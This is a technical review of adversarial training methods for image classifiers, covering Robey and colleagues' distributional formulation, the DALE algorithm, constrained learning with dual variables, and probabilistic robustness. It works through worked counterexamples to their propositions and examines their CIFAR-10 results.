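For any cut-off $\mu$ from 0 up to 2, the expected loss is $2-(2-\mu)/3$. As $\mu$ approaches 2, the expected loss tends to the true maximum, and the length of the interval of perturbations that the density covers shrinks to zero.

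### Does training need the worst perturbation?

Robey and colleagues note that $\mathcal P^q$ contains no distribution concentrated on a single point. They infer that the best distribution is spread out, and that finding a worst-case perturbation is "not essential" for solving the robust problem. Robey likewise writes in a figure caption in his dissertation that a spread-out $\lambda^\star$ can recover the worst-case loss.

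In the example, no density does so. The expected loss falls short of 2 by

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\lambda(\delta)\,(1-\delta)\,d\delta,$$

which is positive for every density, because a density gives the single point $\delta=1$ no probability. Whatever density we choose, another with more of its weight near 1 does better. The problem has a least upper bound of 2 but no maximiser, so the formula in Proposition 3.2 cannot be one. The best distribution looks spread out only because the definition of $\mathcal P^q$ rules out the alternative. If we allowed every probability distribution, a maximiser would exist, and it would put all its weight on $\delta=1$.

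A density can reach the maximum loss only if the loss is flat at its peak. For example, if the loss counts errors and an attack succeeds on a region with positive volume, a uniform density on that region has an expected loss of 1. Cross-entropy usually isn't flat at its peak, so usually no density reaches its maximum.

The proof of Proposition 3.2, in Appendix C of the 2021 paper, shows where the formula comes from. It begins by letting $\lambda^\star$ be a solution of the inner problem, which assumes that one exists. Since $\lambda^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal P^2$, the integral of its square is at most some finite number $b$. The proof then adds this limit to the problem as a new constraint:

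$$\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta\le b.$$

With the extra constraint, the problem has a solution. Let $\gamma'$ be the Lagrange multiplier for the new constraint and $\mu$ the multiplier for the requirement that $\lambda$ integrates to 1. At each $\delta$, the Lagrangian contains $\lambda\,(\ell-\mu)-\gamma'\lambda^2$, which is largest at $\lambda=(\ell-\mu)/(2\gamma')$, or at $\lambda=0$ if that value is negative. Setting $\gamma=2\gamma'$ gives the closed form.

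So the closed form is correct for a different problem, in which the attacker may choose only densities that are not too concentrated. The proof assumes the two problems are equivalent, which is true only if the original has a solution and $b$ is large enough to allow it. Robey repeats these steps in the dissertation, including the assumption that a solution exists.

In the example, the best expected loss under the limit is $2-4/(9b)$ for $b\ge2/3$. Doubling $b$ halves the distance to the true maximum of 2, but no finite $b$ reaches it. Replacing the maximum over densities with a least upper bound would repair the first proposition, and adding the limit $b$ would repair the second.

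Robey and colleagues note that as $\gamma$ goes to zero, the density collapses onto a perturbation that maximizes the loss, and that in practice $\gamma$ is unknown and may be arbitrarily close to zero. For the sloping loss in the example, the problem is worse, because every positive $\gamma$ gives too small an answer.

This error can change which model training selects. A model whose loss is 1.5 for every perturbation has a lower worst-case loss than the model with loss $1+\delta$, 1.5 against 2. But at cut-off 0 their expected losses are 1.5 and 1.33, so training on this density would choose the less robust model. Limiting the integral of $\lambda^2$ by the same $b$ for both models gives the right choice only if $b$ is above $8/9$, and for a real network that threshold is unknown.

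The weaker claim that perturbations close to the worst are good enough does hold. If the loss at every sampled perturbation is within 0.01 of the maximum, the average loss is too. But a single perturbation found by PGD with a loss that close to the maximum would also be good enough, so this is no reason to prefer sampling to searching.

### Sampling in thousands of dimensions

Even with the limit $b$ in place, the inner problem is hard to solve in practice, although its linearity makes it easy in theory. Finding $\mu$ for a given $b$ requires integrating over all of $\Delta$, which has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. Drawing useful samples requires finding the regions where the loss is high, which is much the same problem as finding a strong attack.

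Robey and colleagues avoid the unknown constants by setting the cut-off to 0. The density is then proportional to the loss itself. They call this an over-smoothed version of the best density and acknowledge that it is suboptimal. How suboptimal depends on how much the loss varies under random noise. If $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the loss under uniformly random perturbations, the expected loss under the new density is

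$$\frac{\int\ell^2}{\int\ell}=\frac{m^2+v}{m}=m+\frac{v}{m}.$$

In the one-dimensional example, $m=1$ and $v=1/3$, which gives $4/3$ as before. Now suppose there are $d$ pixels, each of which can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss is 1 plus the average change. The maximum is still 2, but the random changes mostly cancel, so $v$ falls to $1/(3d)$. With $d=3{,}072$, the expected loss is about 1.0001, barely above the expected loss under uniform noise.

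The two-pixel model from the first section shows the problem. The PGD attack raised its loss to 0.76, while uniform noise with the same limit on each pixel gives an average loss of 0.636. Sampling in proportion to the loss raises that average only to about 0.640, roughly 3% of the way from random noise to the worst case.

Real networks have more complicated losses, and the variance can be larger. But an attack is most interesting when random noise does little harm and a carefully chosen perturbation does a lot. In that case $v/m$ is small, and sampling perturbations exactly in proportion to their loss would be a weak form of adversarial training.

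Robey and colleagues also claim that for models that are linear in their parameters, such as logistic regression, the new formulation turns a non-convex problem into a convex one. But with a convex loss, the original problem is already convex in $\theta$, because the maximum of convex functions is convex, a fact they use in their own Appendix D. The inner search over $\delta$ can be hard for such models, and replacing it with an average helps only if we can sample from the right density.

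### Familiar methods as choices of $\lambda$

The distributional form is more convincing as a way to compare training methods. Averaging the loss over any fixed distribution $\lambda$ on $\Delta$ gives a lower bound on the robust risk, and any valid $t$ gives an upper bound. Methods that train on perturbed images differ in how they choose $\lambda$ and in how close their lower bound comes to the worst case.

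Random augmentation fixes the perturbation distribution $\lambda$ in advance. Training with a Gaussian $\lambda$ adds random noise to every image. Cutout removes random patches, and CutMix replaces them with patches from other images. Robey and colleagues argue that robustness can improve further if $\lambda$ adapts to the network, since the best density depends on the loss around each image and is not Gaussian.

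Some of these methods fit the general idea of Proposition 3.1 better than its exact statement. A Gaussian has unbounded support, so some of its samples fall outside $\Delta$. Another method in the paper's appendix uses a generative model to turn a few random numbers into a perturbation of the whole image. The possible perturbations then lie on a surface with no volume, so they have no density over pixel changes. One solution is to define the density over the numbers that control the change. For example, if $\delta$ is the angle by which an image rotates, $\lambda$ can be an ordinary density on an interval of angles.

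PGD is the limit of the sampling algorithm as the noise goes to zero. The sampler in the 2021 paper is a form of Langevin Monte Carlo, which steps uphill on the logarithm of the loss and adds random noise. A temperature $T$ controls the amount of noise. In the standard Gaussian version with small steps, the samples approach a density proportional to $\ell^{1/T}$, which at $T=1$ is the density with cut-off 0. In the one-dimensional example, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected loss from 1.33 to 1.83.

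The paper's main version takes the sign of the gradient plus noise, so without the noise its step is the PGD update with $\log\ell$ in place of $\ell$. The gradient of $\log\ell$ is the gradient of $\ell$ divided by $\ell$. The loss is positive, so dividing by it doesn't change any signs, and with cross-entropy as the loss the two updates are identical. A single step gives FGSM. PGD is a limiting case of the algorithm, but it puts all the probability on the point the search reaches. That distribution is outside $\mathcal P^q$, so it isn't one of the densities that Proposition 3.1 allows.

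In experiments, DALE, the training algorithm built on this sampler, worked best with very little noise, near the PGD end of this range. Robey and colleagues found that robustness began to fall once the noise coefficient $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ rose above $10^{-4}$. Exact sampling at cut-off 0 could be little better than random noise, so DALE's results are better evidence for slightly noisy gradient ascent than for the density in the theory.

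**Distributionally robust optimisation** trains a model against the worst data distribution in a chosen set. Robey and colleagues say that suitable choices of $\lambda$ recover it, but the appendix they cite for details doesn't derive this. If we draw a labelled image from the data and then a perturbation from $\lambda(\delta|x,y)$, the perturbed images follow a new distribution. Searching over all $\lambda$ therefore means searching over the distributions reachable by moving each image within $\Delta$. Distributionally robust optimisation over that set corresponds to the whole inner maximization, while a single $\lambda$ gives only one distribution in the set. Versions that limit the average distance moved don't correspond to this maximization, because they can move one image beyond $\varepsilon$ if others move less.

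The limit on the integral of $\lambda^2$ gives a second connection. If $V$ is the volume of $\Delta$, then

$$V\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)^2\,d\delta-1$$

is the chi-squared divergence between $\lambda$ and the uniform density. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as $\lambda$ becomes more concentrated. In the one-dimensional example it is $1/3$ at cut-off 0 and $5/3$ at cut-off 1. The corrected Proposition 3.2 therefore solves a distributionally robust problem in which the attacker starts from uniform noise and may distort it by a limited amount.

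Limiting the height of the density instead gives a simpler answer. If $\lambda$ can be at most four times the uniform density, the attacker does best by spreading it evenly over the worst quarter of the perturbations. In the example, these run from 0.5 to 1, and their average loss is 1.75. This average over the worst share is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the groups used a year later to train classifiers that are allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations.

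## Training for robustness under a limit on clean error

The distribution over perturbations concerns only the attacker's side of robust training. Robey and colleagues handle clean accuracy separately, by limiting the clean loss to $c$ as in the constrained problem from the first section, whereas TRADES balances the two losses with a fixed weight. When both losses are convex in the parameters, each limit has a matching weight as long as some parameters bring the clean loss strictly below that limit, and the only difficulty is finding the weight. For a neural network, a matching weight may not exist.

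### Limits that no fixed weight can meet

Suppose training can produce only three models:

| Model | Clean loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the clean loss may be at most 0.5, B is the best choice. But no value of $\nu$ makes B the minimiser of the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss, because B has a lower total than A only if $\nu$ is below 0.67, and a lower total than C only if $\nu$ is above 1.6.

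Adjusting $\nu$ during training doesn't help here. When $\nu$ is below 1.25, training returns C, which exceeds the limit, so $\nu$ rises. When $\nu$ is above 1.25, training returns A, which is well under the limit, so $\nu$ falls. The dual value at $\nu=1.25$ is 1.625 and the best robust loss within the limit is 1.8, so the duality gap is 0.175.

### Why richer classes have smaller gaps

The gap shrinks if training can also produce averages of models. One such model outputs 62.5% of A's output plus 37.5% of C's on every input. If the loss is convex in the output, as cross-entropy is, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so this model's clean loss is at most $0.625\times0.2+0.375\times1.0=0.5$. The same inequality holds at every perturbed input, so its robust loss is at most 1.625. The model therefore meets the limit, and its robust loss is no higher than the old dual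 value.

A class of models is convex if it contains every weighted average of its models' outputs, and training over such a class has zero duality gap as long as some model stays strictly below the limit. Convexity of the class is separate from convexity in the parameters $\theta$. Averaging the weights of two networks can produce one that performs badly, but running them side by side and averaging their outputs gives a single network of twice the width. Networks of one fixed size therefore don't form a convex class, though a large class may contain a close match for each average. The duality gap then depends on how close those matches are.

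*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves zero gap without requiring convex losses, for problems in which the model can be any function from a sufficiently large class. The proof requires a finite set of labels and an input distribution that gives no single input positive probability. Under those conditions, the achievable combinations of losses form a convex set. Roughly, a function can copy A on some inputs and C on the others, which mixes their losses in any proportion. This splicing is harder to justify for robust losses, because the worst loss at $x$ also depends on the function's values at nearby inputs, where it may have switched to the other model. Robey and colleagues instead assume a convex loss and rely on averaging outputs.

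### How many examples a constraint costs

In *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) studied the error from solving the dual problem with a finite-dimensional model and a finite sample. Chamon and Ribeiro developed this analysis into a general theory in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*.

In ordinary learning theory, a class of models is learnable if enough examples make it possible, with high probability, to find a model whose expected loss is close to the best in the class. Chamon and Ribeiro add that the model must also come close to satisfying every constraint on new data. They prove that, for bounded losses, a class is learnable in this stricter sense exactly when it is learnable in the ordinary one. Both cases need a number of examples of order

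$$\frac{h+\log(1/q)}{\tau^2},$$

where $h$ is the VC dimension (a measure of how many labellings the class can fit), $q$ is the probability of failure and $\tau$ is the allowed error. Halving $\tau$ requires four times as many examples, with or without constraints.

This result is about data and leaves the computation unsolved. The learner in the theorem has to minimise the training loss subject to the constraints, and for a neural network even finding parameters that satisfy them can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore turn to the dual problem, which requires only ordinary training with different weights. If every function in a convex class has a network within $\alpha$ of it, they show that the dual solution's excess loss includes a fixed term

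$$(1+\text{sum of the dual variables})\,M\alpha,$$

where $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. More data cannot remove this term, but a richer network can reduce it. Demanding constraints have large dual variables and make it worse.

In one experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro used the dual variables to identify the people for whom a constraint was hardest to meet. A small network predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and reversing the recorded gender changed its prediction for about 8% of test cases. They gave each person in the training set a separate constraint limiting that change, and the resulting classifier was insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set. Non-white people, people born outside the US and married people were over-represented among the 20% of people with the largest dual variables.

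For robustness, they minimised clean loss subject to a limit on loss under attack, rather than the reverse. The theory covers both arrangements, and the choice depends on which requirement a user can state in advance.

### The guarantee for robust training

Proposition 4.4 in the 2021 paper applies this theory to the problem with a clean-loss limit. It assumes a loss that is convex in the model's output and has Lipschitz constant $M$, and three further conditions:

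- For any average of two models' outputs, the class contains a model whose output is within $\alpha$ of it at every input.
- Some model has an expected clean loss below $c-M\alpha$, so the limit leaves a little room.
- With high probability, the average robust loss on $N$ training examples is within $\zeta_R$ of its expected value for every model in the class at once, and the average clean loss is within $\zeta_N$ of its own.

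Let $P^\star$ be the lowest robust risk within the limit, and let $\hat D^\star$ be the value of the dual problem on the training data. The proposition then states that, with high probability,

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_N).$$

Here $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two optimal dual variables, one for the training data and one for the full distribution with all averages of models allowed. The first term accounts for averages missing from the model class, and the second accounts for the finite sample.

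The first term is too small. Take a single image with a target output of 0, and let the loss be the absolute value of the output, so that $M=1$. The attacker can either leave the image alone or make one particular change to it. One model outputs 0 on the clean image and 2 on the altered one. The only other model outputs 0.2 and 1.8. Any average of the two is within 0.1 of one of them, so $\alpha=0.1$. With $c=0.19$, only the model with outputs 0 and 2 meets the limit, and $P^\star=2$. The dual value is

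$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\,\min(2-0.19\nu,\;1.8+0.01\nu)=1.81.$$

There is no sampling error because there is only one image, so the bound allows a gap of 0.1. The actual gap is 0.19.

The mistake is in Appendix D. The proof compares the original Lagrangian with one whose limit is $M\alpha$ tighter, but omits the difference between them, $M\alpha$ times the dual variable. Restoring it changes the first term to $(1+\tilde\nu)M\alpha$, where $\tilde\nu$ is the dual variable for the tighter limit. In the example, $\tilde\nu=1$, which gives 0.2. Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem already has this factor, but Robey's dissertation repeats the bound without it.

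The correction matters most for strict limits. Robey and colleagues show that if some model has zero clean loss and a robust risk of $R_0$, the dual variable for the limit $c$ is at most $R_0/c$. With $R_0=5$, this bound is 10 for $c=0.5$ and 50 for $c=0.1$. A strict limit can therefore turn a small mismatch $\alpha$ into a large gap.

The sampling term is also large in practice. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. With such a gap, a guarantee based on $\zeta_R$ gives little information about robustness on new data. The clean-loss guarantee is more informative because it depends only on $\zeta_N$.

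The second guarantee, on feasibility, is that at the optimal dual variable for the training data, at least one model that minimises the Lagrangian has an expected clean loss of at most $c+\zeta_N$. In the three-model example, A and C both minimise the Lagrangian at $\nu=1.25$, so training could return either. A meets the limit, but C has twice the allowed clean loss.

A meets the limit but isn't the best choice, because B also meets it and has a lower robust loss (1.8 rather than 2.0). The proposition compares $\hat D^\star$ with the best robust risk but doesn't bound the robust risk of the feasible model. Adding averages of A and C may not break the tie, because any average whose losses lie on the straight line between A's and C's also minimises the Lagrangian at $\nu=1.25$.

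An augmented Lagrangian can break such ties by also penalising the square of any excess. In the example, set $\nu=0$ and add four times the squared excess over 0.5. The scores of A, B and C become 2.0, 1.8 and 2.0, so training selects B, which no linear penalty could do. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) cites one such method for constrained learning, AL-CoLe, by Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro. The squared penalty makes the duality gap easier to close, but training still has to minimise a non-convex function of the network's parameters.

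### DALE step by step

Robey and colleagues call their algorithm DALE, for dual adversarial learning. It starts with $\nu=0$ and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and set the perturbation $\delta$ of each one to zero.
2. Update each $\delta$ for $L$ steps, using
$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell_{\text{pert}}+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big],$$
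where $\xi$ is random noise. This is the noisy version of PGD from the previous section.
3. Take a gradient step in $\theta$ to lower the robust loss on the perturbed images plus $\nu$ times the clean loss on the originals.
4. Replace $\nu$ with $\nu+\eta_d\,(\text{average clean loss}-c)$, or with zero if that is negative.

In the paper's plots for CIFAR-10, the clean loss starts above the limit $c$, and $\nu$ climbs for several passes through the data. Once the clean loss falls below $c$, $\nu$ declines and the robust loss dominates again.

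Chamon and Ribeiro prove that their version of the algorithm comes close to the optimal value, provided that each update of $\nu$ follows a nearly complete minimisation over $\theta$. They acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the two updates simply alternate. DALE alternates them, which takes much less computation. Robey and colleagues use a smaller step size for $\nu$ so that the network's parameters have time to adjust as it changes. They also trained for 200 passes to let $\nu$ stabilise before the first cut in the learning rate. Shortening the baselines' schedule to 120 passes barely changed their results, so the longer schedule probably doesn't explain DALE's lead.

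The losses in steps 2 and 3 can differ from the clean loss. For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used cross-entropy on clean images and the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, in steps 2 and 3. They note that TRADES uses the same divergence to search for perturbations. If the divergence compares the outputs on $x$ and $x+\delta$, as in TRADES, it is zero when $\delta=0$. Its logarithm is then undefined, so the code needs a small random start, which the published steps omit.

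In the original problem the limit protects clean accuracy, but with this choice it is also the only thing that makes the network learn the labels. A network that gives every image the same output has a KL divergence of zero under any attack, though its clean cross-entropy on ten equally common classes is at least $\ln10\approx2.30$. Without the clean-loss term, this network would minimize the training objective.

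### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, by each method and tested it with 20-step PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, $c=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, $c=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, $c=1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |
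| DALE, $\nu$ fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

At $c=0.8$, DALE has higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training, TRADES and MART. The paper is inconsistent about which limits produced these numbers. Its appendix gives the 82.1% result for $c=1.1$, and one appendix table lists a clean accuracy of 83.8% for $c=0.8$. That table also lists a network with 85.3% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy at $c=0.7$, so the main claim of over 85% clean and over 50% robust accuracy doesn't depend on the inconsistent entry for $c=0.8$.

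Relaxing the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises robust accuracy from 31.2% to 48.4%. Relaxing it further to 1.1 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.9 points but raises robust accuracy by only 3.3 points. Most of the gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from the first relaxation, and a developer who tried only very strict limits would miss it.

The constraint limits the average cross-entropy on clean data, which doesn't determine the error rate. An average cross-entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% for the correct class, which is often enough for that class to rank first. Someone who needs 85% clean accuracy therefore still has to train with several values of $c$ to find one that works. However, $c$ is easier to interpret than the weight it replaces, because it is a limit on a measurable loss, while the weight has no direct meaning.

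In the exact problem, loosening the limit cannot increase the best robust risk, because every model that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. The robust accuracy of ResNet-50, a deeper network, nevertheless peaked at 52.0% at $c=0.6$ and fell to 49.9% at $c=1.1$. The KL objective may be one reason, because it rewards stable outputs even when they are wrong. The network's clean accuracy also fell over this range, from 86.1% to 80.4%.

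DALE took 421 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, about the same as TRADES and nearly 50% more than PGD training. It may not need all ten of its gradient steps, because with three it reached 84.0% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy, slightly better than ten-step PGD training on both. On MNIST, where most methods already do well, DALE's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 94.5%, compared with 94.0% for TRADES.

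### How much the dual update adds

To test the dual update, Robey and colleagues also ran DALE with $\nu$ fixed at values from 0.1 to 1.0. None of the resulting networks reached 50% robust accuracy, and the team concluded that DALE's robustness depends on adapting $\nu$ during training.

The results don't establish that. A fixed weight of 0.1 beats the adaptive version at $c=0.5$ on both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also rose almost steadily as the fixed weight fell, from 45.8% at 1.0 to 49.5% at 0.1, the smallest weight tested. Smaller weights put more emphasis on robustness, so they are the natural comparison for the adaptive runs with looser limits. A more direct test would train a new network with $\nu$ fixed at its final value from an adaptive run.

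The comparison with TRADES also suggests that something else accounts for much of DALE's advantage. TRADES minimises clean cross-entropy plus a multiple of the KL divergence, which was 6 in this baseline. Dividing the loss by 6 gives the KL divergence plus about 0.17 times the clean cross-entropy, which is essentially DALE's objective with $\nu$ fixed at 0.17. Yet DALE with $\nu$ fixed at 0.1 or 0.2 had a clean accuracy above 86%, compared with 80.7% for TRADES, and the two methods had almost the same robust accuracy.

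The dual update can't explain those six points, because neither method used it. The small amount of noise and the scale of the loss might both contribute. Multiplying a loss by 6 makes each gradient step six times as large if the learning rate stays the same, and weakens the relative effect of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Running TRADES with its loss divided by 6 would show how much of the difference comes from scale.

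Robey and colleagues evaluated DALE only with FGSM and PGD, and chose its settings by accuracy under PGD on held-out images. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results or how much accuracy varies between repeated runs, so leads of one or two points in robust accuracy are weak evidence. The clean-accuracy lead over TRADES is larger and doesn't depend on the attack, but the fixed-weight version has it too. In his dissertation, Robey makes a more modest claim than in the original paper. He writes that DALE performs similarly to the best baselines and outperforms them in some cases.

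## Robustness to most perturbations instead of all

DALE limits how much clean accuracy a model loses by becoming robust, but it still trains the model to withstand every perturbation in $\Delta$. In 2022, Robey and colleagues relaxed that requirement with probabilistic robustness, which lets a classifier fail on a small share of perturbations. In the Gaussian model in high dimensions, allowing even a tiny share of failures removes almost all of the loss in clean accuracy. For the same geometric reason, it can also remove almost all the protection against a deliberate attack.

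### Counting failures

Choose a probability distribution over $\Delta$, usually the uniform one, and a tolerance $\rho$. A classifier $h$ makes an error on the labelled input $(x,y)$ if

$$\mathbb P_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho.$$

The goal is to minimise the share of inputs with such errors. With $\rho=0.01$, an image passes if at least 99% of random perturbations leave the prediction correct, no matter how easily an attacker could find the other 1%. Control engineers and operations researchers have long set requirements this way, because a few very rare cases can determine a design that must survive every conceivable one.

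This definition treats the unperturbed image like any perturbed version of it. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a classifier whose region for the wrong class has a thin spike ending at a data point. The classifier gets that point wrong but most of the surrounding perturbations right, so the point adds nothing to the loss. The paper modifies the definition so that every input the model misclassifies without a perturbation also counts toward the loss.

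For a general loss, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum with what they call the $\rho$-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}_{\delta}\;\ell(\delta)=\inf\{u:\ \mathbb P_\delta[\ell(\delta)>u]\le\rho\}.$$

This is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. At $\rho=0.01$ it is the 99th percentile. A later section of the same paper mistakenly gives it as $F^{-1}(\rho)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function. At $\rho=0.01$ that would be the 1st percentile, the loss at nearly the mildest perturbation. The error does not carry over to the training algorithm, which uses the correct end of the distribution.

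### Between the average and the worst case

Other researchers had already proposed compromises between average and worst-case loss. Rice and colleagues (2021) use the $L^q$ norm of the loss, $(\mathbb E[\ell^q])^{1/q}$. Li and colleagues (2020) use a tilted loss, $\frac1t\log\mathbb E[e^{t\ell}]$. Both give more weight to high losses as $q$ or $t$ grows.

Suppose ten equally likely perturbations of an image have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 8. The last column of the table gives the same quantities after the largest loss doubles to 16.

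| Quantity | Worst loss 8 | Worst loss 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $L^q$ norm, $q=2$ | 2.55 | 5.07 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 5.70 | 13.70 |
| Maximum | 8 | 16 |

Only the quantile ignores the size of the worst loss. Its parameter $\rho$ is also easy to interpret, as the share of perturbations that a user is willing to ignore. Robey and colleagues object that the values of $q$ and $t$ do not indicate what kind of robustness the trained model will have. They add that the $L^q$ norm is hard to compute during training and that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable when $t$ is large.

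At $\rho=0$ the quantile is the largest loss, ignoring losses on a set of zero volume. At $\rho=1/2$ it is the median loss, which equals the average loss if the losses are distributed symmetrically. The paper states that a symmetric distribution of perturbations is enough to make this average-case training, but symmetric perturbations can produce asymmetric losses. For example, if $\delta$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and the loss is $\delta^2$, the median loss is 0.25 and the average is 0.33.

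### The Gaussian model again

Suppose the two Gaussian classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $\delta$ is uniform on the Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. If a rule compares the position of $x$ along $\mu$ with a threshold, only the component of $\delta$ in that direction affects it. Let $v_\rho$ be the distance that this component exceeds with probability $\rho$. A positive point then fails unless it lies at least $v_\rho$ above the threshold, and a negative point fails unless it lies at least $v_\rho$ below it.

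The errors are therefore exactly those that an attacker with radius $v_\rho$ would cause. For $\rho$ up to 1/2, the best linear rule is the earlier robust rule with $v_\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

It remains to find $v_\rho$. A random $\delta$ spreads its length over all $d$ coordinates, so for large $d$ any single component is close to normal with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. This gives

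$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3{,}072$, and for $\rho=0.01$ the effective shift is $2.33\,\varepsilon/55.4\approx0.042\,\varepsilon$. With equally common classes, $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the error rates are:

| Requirement | Effective shift | Error |
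|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean input | 0 | 2.3% |
| Correct on 99% of perturbations, $d=3{,}072$ | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| Correct on 99% of perturbations, $d=100$ | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| Correct on 99% of perturbations, $d=2$ | 0.93 | 14.3% |
| Correct on every perturbation | 1 | 15.9% |

Requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all also helps when the classes are unequal in size. With only 10% of points positive, in 3,072 dimensions, a 1% tolerance raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.56 and the clean error on the rare class from 7.3% to 7.5%, while full robustness raises them to 1.10 and 18.4%.

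Linear regression behaves the same way. In the earlier example, the worst perturbation raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25, but in 3,072 dimensions 99% of random perturbations leave it below about 1.04.

For any fixed $\rho>0$, the gap between the probabilistic error and the Bayes rule's clean error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, but at $\rho=0$ it does not shrink. Robey and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at $\rho=0$. The jump appears only as $d\to\infty$. With $d$ fixed, the effective shift $v_\rho$ rises continuously to $\varepsilon$ as $\rho$ falls to 0, though extremely slowly. In 3,072 dimensions, $\rho$ would have to be about $10^{-194}$ for $v_\rho$ to reach even half of $\varepsilon$.

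Robey and colleagues prove that the shifted rule is optimal only among linear rules. They assume Euclidean balls in the proof, but their experiments limit the change to each pixel. Under a per-pixel limit, how much the shift shrinks depends on how a linear classifier spreads its weights. If all 3,072 weights are equal, a 1% tolerance reduces the shift to 2.4% of its worst-case value, because random changes mostly cancel. If the classifier uses a single pixel, nothing cancels and the shift is still 98% of the worst case.

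### How many examples does it take?

Proposition 4.2 of the 2022 paper shows that for any level $\rho_o$ below 1/2, there is a class of classifiers, built for that level, for which worst-case learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. For the same class, learning with a tolerance between $\rho_o$ and $1-\rho_o$ needs no more examples than ordinary learning. This result is much narrower than the paper's claim, in its list of contributions, that probabilistically robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning.

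For $\rho_o=0.01$, the construction starts with eight points whose neighbourhoods don't overlap. Each of the 256 eight-digit binary strings defines one classifier, which predicts 0 on tiny patches and 1 everywhere else. The classifier has a patch near point $i$ only if digit $i$ of its string is 1. Together, its patches take up at most 1% of the volume of one neighbourhood.

Suppose the correct label of all eight points is 1. Under worst-case robustness, a single patch makes a classifier fail at a point, so the 256 classifiers produce every possible pattern of failures on the eight points. The number of examples needed to tell them apart is proportional to the number of points. With a tolerance of 1% or more, the patches are too small to affect the loss, so every classifier in the class has the same loss on every example.

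The saving arises because all the classifiers share the same loss, so there is no need to learn which one is best, and examples are needed only to estimate that loss. The paper also calls the advantage exponential, but in this construction the ratio between the two numbers of examples grows like $\log_2(1/\rho_o)$. A thousandfold saving would require a $\rho_o$ of about $2^{-1000}$. The proposition does not show what happens for the classes that people actually train, a question that later work on learnability studied.

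### Training on the worst share

The quantile is awkward to minimise. On a finite sample it is the loss at one particular perturbation, so its gradient ignores all the others, and the chosen perturbation can change abruptly as the network changes. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the CVaR, the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations. It is never smaller than the quantile, and it has a convenient form:

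$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell)=\min_{\alpha}\;\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[\ell(\delta)-\alpha\big]_+.$$

For the ten losses above and $\rho=0.2$, the expression on the right is 5.35 at $\alpha=0$, 4.3 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 8 at $\alpha=8$. Its minimum is 4.3, which it reaches at the quantile 0.5 and at other values of $\alpha$. The search over $\alpha$ is convex for any network, whereas PGD's search over $\delta$ is not.

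CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, but it can still be far larger. Suppose that only one of ten perturbations fools a two-class model, half of what a 20% tolerance allows. The quantile can then be 0.5, which corresponds to a correct prediction because the cross-entropy is below 0.69, while the CVaR is more than eight times as large. Doubling the worst loss would nearly double the CVaR and leave the quantile unchanged, so the CVaR can exceed the quantile by any amount. Training on CVaR therefore continues to penalize errors on perturbations that the definition of probabilistic robustness lets the network ignore.

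The overshoot is milder if the loss simply counts errors. If a share $s$ of perturbations causes an error, the original definition assigns a loss of 0 when $s\le\rho$ and 1 otherwise. Bungert and colleagues show that the CVaR version assigns a loss of $\min(s/\rho,1)$. At a tolerance of 1%, an image that fails on 0.5% of perturbations thus has a loss of 0.5 instead of 0. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) does the opposite of CVaR and gives the least weight to the most damaging of the sampled perturbations.

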